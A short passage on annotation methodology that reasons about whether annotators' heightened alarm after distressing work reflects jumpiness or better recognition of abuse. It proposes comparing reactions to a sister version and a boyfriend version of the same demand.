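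The developer might then discount the extra 20 alarmed annotators in the other group, because their alarm seems to have come from the distressing work. But reading about abuse may have helped them recognise it. The developer could test this by showing the sister version to other annotators straight after the same distressing work. If it alarms them as often as the boyfriend version does, the work has probably made people jumpy. If only the boyfriend's demand alarms them, the work has made people better at spotting the danger, and the labels from the extra 20 should count as much as those from the 15.
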